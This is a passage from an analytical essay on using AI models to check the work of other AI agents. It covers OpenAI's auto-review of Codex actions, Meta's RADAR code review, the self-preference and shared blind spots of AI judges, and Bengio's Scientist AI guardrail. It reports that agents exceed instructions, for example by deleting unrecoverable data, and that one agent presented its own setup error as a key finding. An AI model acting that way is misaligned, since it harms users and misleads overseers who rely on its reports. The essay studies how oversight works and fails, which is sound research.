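The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It denied 90.3 percent of cases the researchers made up in which the agent exceeded its instructions, for example by deleting something it could not restore.

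The share of the reviewer's denials that are correct depends on these rates and on how often Codex oversteps. If Codex oversteps in 1 of every 1,000 reviewed actions, then among 100,000 actions the reviewer would stop about 90 of the 100 bad ones. It would also deny about 900 good ones, assuming users were right to approve them, so only one denial in 11 would be correct. A person who received these denials would soon stop reading them, but they go to Codex with a reason, and Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. A checker that reports to a machine can therefore raise far more false alarms and still be useful than one that reports to a person.

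The other 10 bad actions would go ahead without human review. That may still be an improvement, since tired users might have approved more than 10. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the same test cases people would have denied.

Auto-review keeps the intent check but loses much of what made checking safe. If a radiologist's checker fails silently, her own report goes out as it would have before AI, but if auto-review wrongly approves a machine's action, that action goes ahead, so the worst case is no longer the same as having no AI. The researchers hope to trust agents as they would employees in the "far future", which could begin as soon as late 2026, according to a footnote.

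### Code changes that no person reviews

Meta has removed human reviewers from some code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year, and the changes that people submitted doubled in size. AI agents accounted for most of the growth. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

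Meta's RADAR system checks most eligible code changes in three stages. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code, such as code covered by financial reporting law. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident in a live product. Finally, a language model reads the code and approves it only if every part falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and accepted 331,720 of them into Meta's code.

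Changes that RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. Much of this difference must arise because RADAR picks changes that look safe. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent would then cause 40 percent of the incidents, so their incident rate would be 13 or 14 times lower than the flagged group's before any AI had read the code. The researchers warn that the comparison is not causal. They add that experts examined the incidents and, it seems, concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, human review of these changes added little protection.

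Some of the paper's other figures are hard to use. It reports that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Presumably the changes that people reviewed took three or four times as long as those they didn't. Meta also relaxed its threshold so that the safest half of changes could qualify, up from the safest quarter. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let more changes through without making the code less safe, but they don't give the earlier approval rate or separate incidents before the new threshold from those after it.

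RADAR puts the argument about track records into practice. Meta's coding agent works from sets of instructions for particular jobs, and each set must go 60 days without an incident, with few reversals or human rejections, before its changes can skip human review. The sets with the best records can have the safest 50 percent of their changes approved automatically, compared with 20 percent for other AI sources. The default limit is stricter for code that people write, at 5 percent, although that code does not need a track record of this kind.

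The use of risk scores has also followed the path Gwern described. Adams and colleagues write that earlier work used such scores to inform reviewers, while RADAR uses them to decide. RADAR also assesses risk rather than intent. A low-risk change can still be one that nobody wanted, and a colleague reading it might have noticed that.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The second claim, about development, depends partly on whether checking is easier than producing. If it is, a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, and companies might get much of the benefit of strong AI without trusting it.

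Everyday examples suggest that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site is working.

OpenAI's test of code review with limited computing power supports the same conclusion. Trębacz and colleagues tested a newer reviewer on serious bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It found a large share of them with only a small fraction of the computation the producer had used to write the code. The reviewer only had to find one flaw in a change, while the producer had to search for a change that worked.

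Two details weaken this result. The test contained only bugs that an AI reviewer had already found once, so it left out those that are hard for AI reviewers to find. As the researchers cut the reviewer's compute, its recall also fell faster on model-written code, which is the fastest-growing kind, than on human-written code.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubts that solutions are generally easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, to this point. If people can easily check solutions, they can hand almost any problem to an AI and reject bad work. Wentworth uses the ordinary objects in his house as an example. He chose and paid for them, yet he expects that close research into almost any of them would turn up flaws he had never noticed. Buyers check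 only for the flaws they know to look for, and people who use an AI's work would do the same.

The halting problem is an extreme case of checking being harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. One answer is that a customer never needs such a procedure, because they can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. That works as long as the customer can recognize when something isn't obvious, but a program with a well-hidden flaw may look simple.

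Distinguishing a checker's flags from its silence removes much of the disagreement. A person can usually verify a possible error that the checker has flagged with far less effort than it took to find. If the checker flags nothing, the implication is that there are no errors anywhere, which is much harder to verify. The sudoku is unusual because a quick check can show either that a flagged error is real or that the whole solution is correct.

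Even a flag can be hard to check. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz recalls that she several times dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right. Flags on slips are easier to check, because the radiologist knows which side she meant. Wentworth's objection applies more strongly to checkers of judgment, such as Penda's, where the machine may draw on knowledge the person lacks.

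### How a good checker improves a producer

Even if checking is easier, building checkers may not be separate from building more capable producers. A company with a good checker can improve a producer without training anything, by having the producer write drafts until one passes.

Suppose 40 percent of a producer's drafts are correct. The checker flags 80 percent of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct ones. Of every 100 drafts, 38 correct ones and 12 faulty ones pass, so 76 percent of the drafts that pass are correct. If the checker is improved to flag 90 percent of the faulty drafts, only 6 of them pass, and the share of passing drafts that are correct rises to 86 percent. The producer has not changed, and each accepted draft takes about two attempts.

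Training makes the gain permanent. In reinforcement learning, the producer writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the producer to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many problems, the producer gets more answers right on the first try. An AI is therefore easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify, which is why Wei considers the gap between checking and solving so important.

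OpenAI already uses checkers both to train models and to review work for people. Trębacz and colleagues rely on automatic checks when they train models to write code, and the talk mentions using developers' reactions to the deployed reviewer as a further training signal. They use different checkers for the two roles, because many false alarms are acceptable in training, where they annoy nobody, but not in a reviewer that people use. A producer that learned to satisfy an overly sensitive checker might also become too cautious to be useful. But the reviewer and the producer are the same underlying model with different tasks, and the researchers expect the two to grow more intelligent together. Auto-review also depends on the model's general ability, since OpenAI found that more powerful models are better both at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

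The more general a checker is, the more it can help improve producers. Weng's dictionary of body parts can catch a wrong-side error, but it can't be used to train a model to read X-rays. A model that can judge whether any proposed treatment is right for the patient would be very useful for training a model that proposes treatments. The checkers that would matter most for supervising strong AI are general in this way, so a company that builds them is also advancing producers. The claim that development through checkers is safer is strongest for narrow checkers, which do little to advance AI.

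### Checkers that resemble the producer

A model that checks its own work, or the work of a closely related model, may favor that work. It may also share the producer's blind spots.

AI judges can favor their own work or that of related models, though the degree varies a great deal. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every model, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom, placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Of the 20 models tested in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favored their own work, nine marked it down and three did neither to a measurable degree. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) tested judges on short stories and found only a slight preference for work from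 the judge's own model family.

Part of models' apparent favoritism toward their own answers may be error. A model that gets a math problem wrong is likely to misjudge other answers to it, and may prefer a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing how a model judges its own answers with how it judges those of a similarly capable model. After the correction, only 51 percent of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. The effect almost disappeared on one set of math problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed it on a broad multiple-choice exam.

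With this correction, some models turn out not to be biased toward their own work, but that doesn't make them more reliable as checkers. They still approve wrong answers that they don't recognize as wrong.

A checker may also do well in testing and worse in use. *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* describes an experiment in which a model judged whether code was correct. The model scored a correct program above a faulty one in 99 of 100 comparisons when it judged a fixed set of code from another source, but in only 89 of 100 when it judged code it had just written. A buyer who tested the model only on stored examples would have missed this drop. Models showed much less of this bias when they judged one another's work, which is a reason to use a checker from a different model family.

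The research group Epoch AI has found the same weakness in office work. It gives models tasks from its own staff's jobs and grades them as it would an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent that mistakes its own setup error for a discovery is unlikely to flag the error on review. A checker that prefers its own work may also flag good human work for differing from what it would have done.

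Shared blind spots can do more damage than favoritism. Suppose a producer makes 10 errors and a checker normally catches 80 percent of errors, leaving 2. If 5 of the 10 come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it misses those 5 and catches 4 of the others, so 6 errors remain.

A checker from another company shares fewer of the producer's tendencies, but its errors are still not independent. On the c-CRAB benchmark, the four code reviewers each found 20 to 32 percent of the problems and together found 41.5 percent. If they had missed problems independently, they would together have found at least 65 percent. Some problems are hard for all of them to find, as some cancers are for both radiologists and software.

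OpenAI uses the same model to write and review code, so it has to watch for blind spots that the two roles share. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed the code after 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on changes written by Codex, compared with 53 percent for changes written by people. They conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on the model's own code. The figures fit that conclusion, but they cover only problems the reviewer raised, so they leave out any it missed because of a shared blind spot.

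### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, contains the fullest proposal for a strong system that judges actions without taking any. The system, called Scientist AI, would be trained to explain the world rather than to please people or achieve goals. Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue the proposal.

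The system would have two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Keeping several theories in play is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose an agent wants to take some action, and three theories about the situation are still possible:

| Theory | Chance that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
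|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 50% |

A system that relied on the likeliest theory would put the risk at 0.1 percent. Weighting all three theories gives 0.06 + 0.3 + 5, or about 5.4 percent. If Scientist AI served as a guardrail for the agent, it would block any action whose estimated risk exceeded a set limit.

The guardrail checks for harm, but the same method would suit checking whether an action matches what the user meant. The system could treat the user's words as evidence of what the user wanted and estimate how likely a given action is to fit. Because it would have no task to finish, it would have less reason than a coding agent to treat a check as an obstacle.

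Gwern's objections to tool AI also apply here. A system that can accurately predict the result of any action has done the first of Karnofsky's two steps, and somebody else can add the second with a few lines of code. The proposal therefore still needs rules about who may use the system and for what. The system would also have to compete with agents that learn by acting. Finally, a system trained only to explain and predict might not stay free of goals. Gwern considered this worry mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents.

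A guardrail must also understand the agent's plans well enough to foresee harm, so it could miss harmful plans made by a much stronger agent. Small risks also add up, so the designers would have to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 for each action, an agent that took 10,000 independent actions right at the limit would have a 63 percent chance of causing harm at least once. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and only building such a system can show whether it could match the judgment of the best agents.

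### When a person writes one sentence

If an agent does nearly all the work, an intent check loses most of its evidence. In the online shop example, the developer left a description, tests and surrounding code, any of which could expose a mistake in the new line. If the shop's owner instead types "make shipping free over $50", an agent writes the code, tests and description from its reading of that one sentence. They will probably agree for that reason, so their agreement is almost no evidence of what the owner wanted.

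For many decisions, the owner never formed an intention that a checker could recover. The agent may have to decide whether a discount counts toward the $50, what happens if a customer returns an item, and whether the offer covers deliveries abroad. If the owner never thought about returns, the agent's choice can't be a slip or a mistake on the owner's part. A checker can only estimate what the owner would want if asked. That takes knowledge of the business and good judgment about it, which are much the same abilities a producer needs. Trębacz acknowledges that even a reviewer with access to all of a project's files often has to guess at the developer's intentions.

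The sentence becomes more important to check, because a mistake in it affects everything that follows. A person who typed "$5" instead of "$50" might once have noticed while writing the code, but an agent could carry the error through the whole shop in minutes. The check is therefore best done before the work starts, when a question such as "Does an order of exactly $50 ship free?" takes the owner a few seconds to answer. A mandate that the user signs before an agent goes shopping serves the same purpose.

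Some checks can still come later. Auto-review compares risky actions with the user's request as they arise, and even a one-sentence request is often enough to show that the user didn't ask for a database to be deleted. A checker could also list the choices that the request left open and show the owner the few that matter most to get right. The owner's answers would provide evidence of intent that the original request did not contain. But each question takes up some of the time the agent saved, so the owner will want few questions, and the agent or its checker will have to decide which are worth asking.
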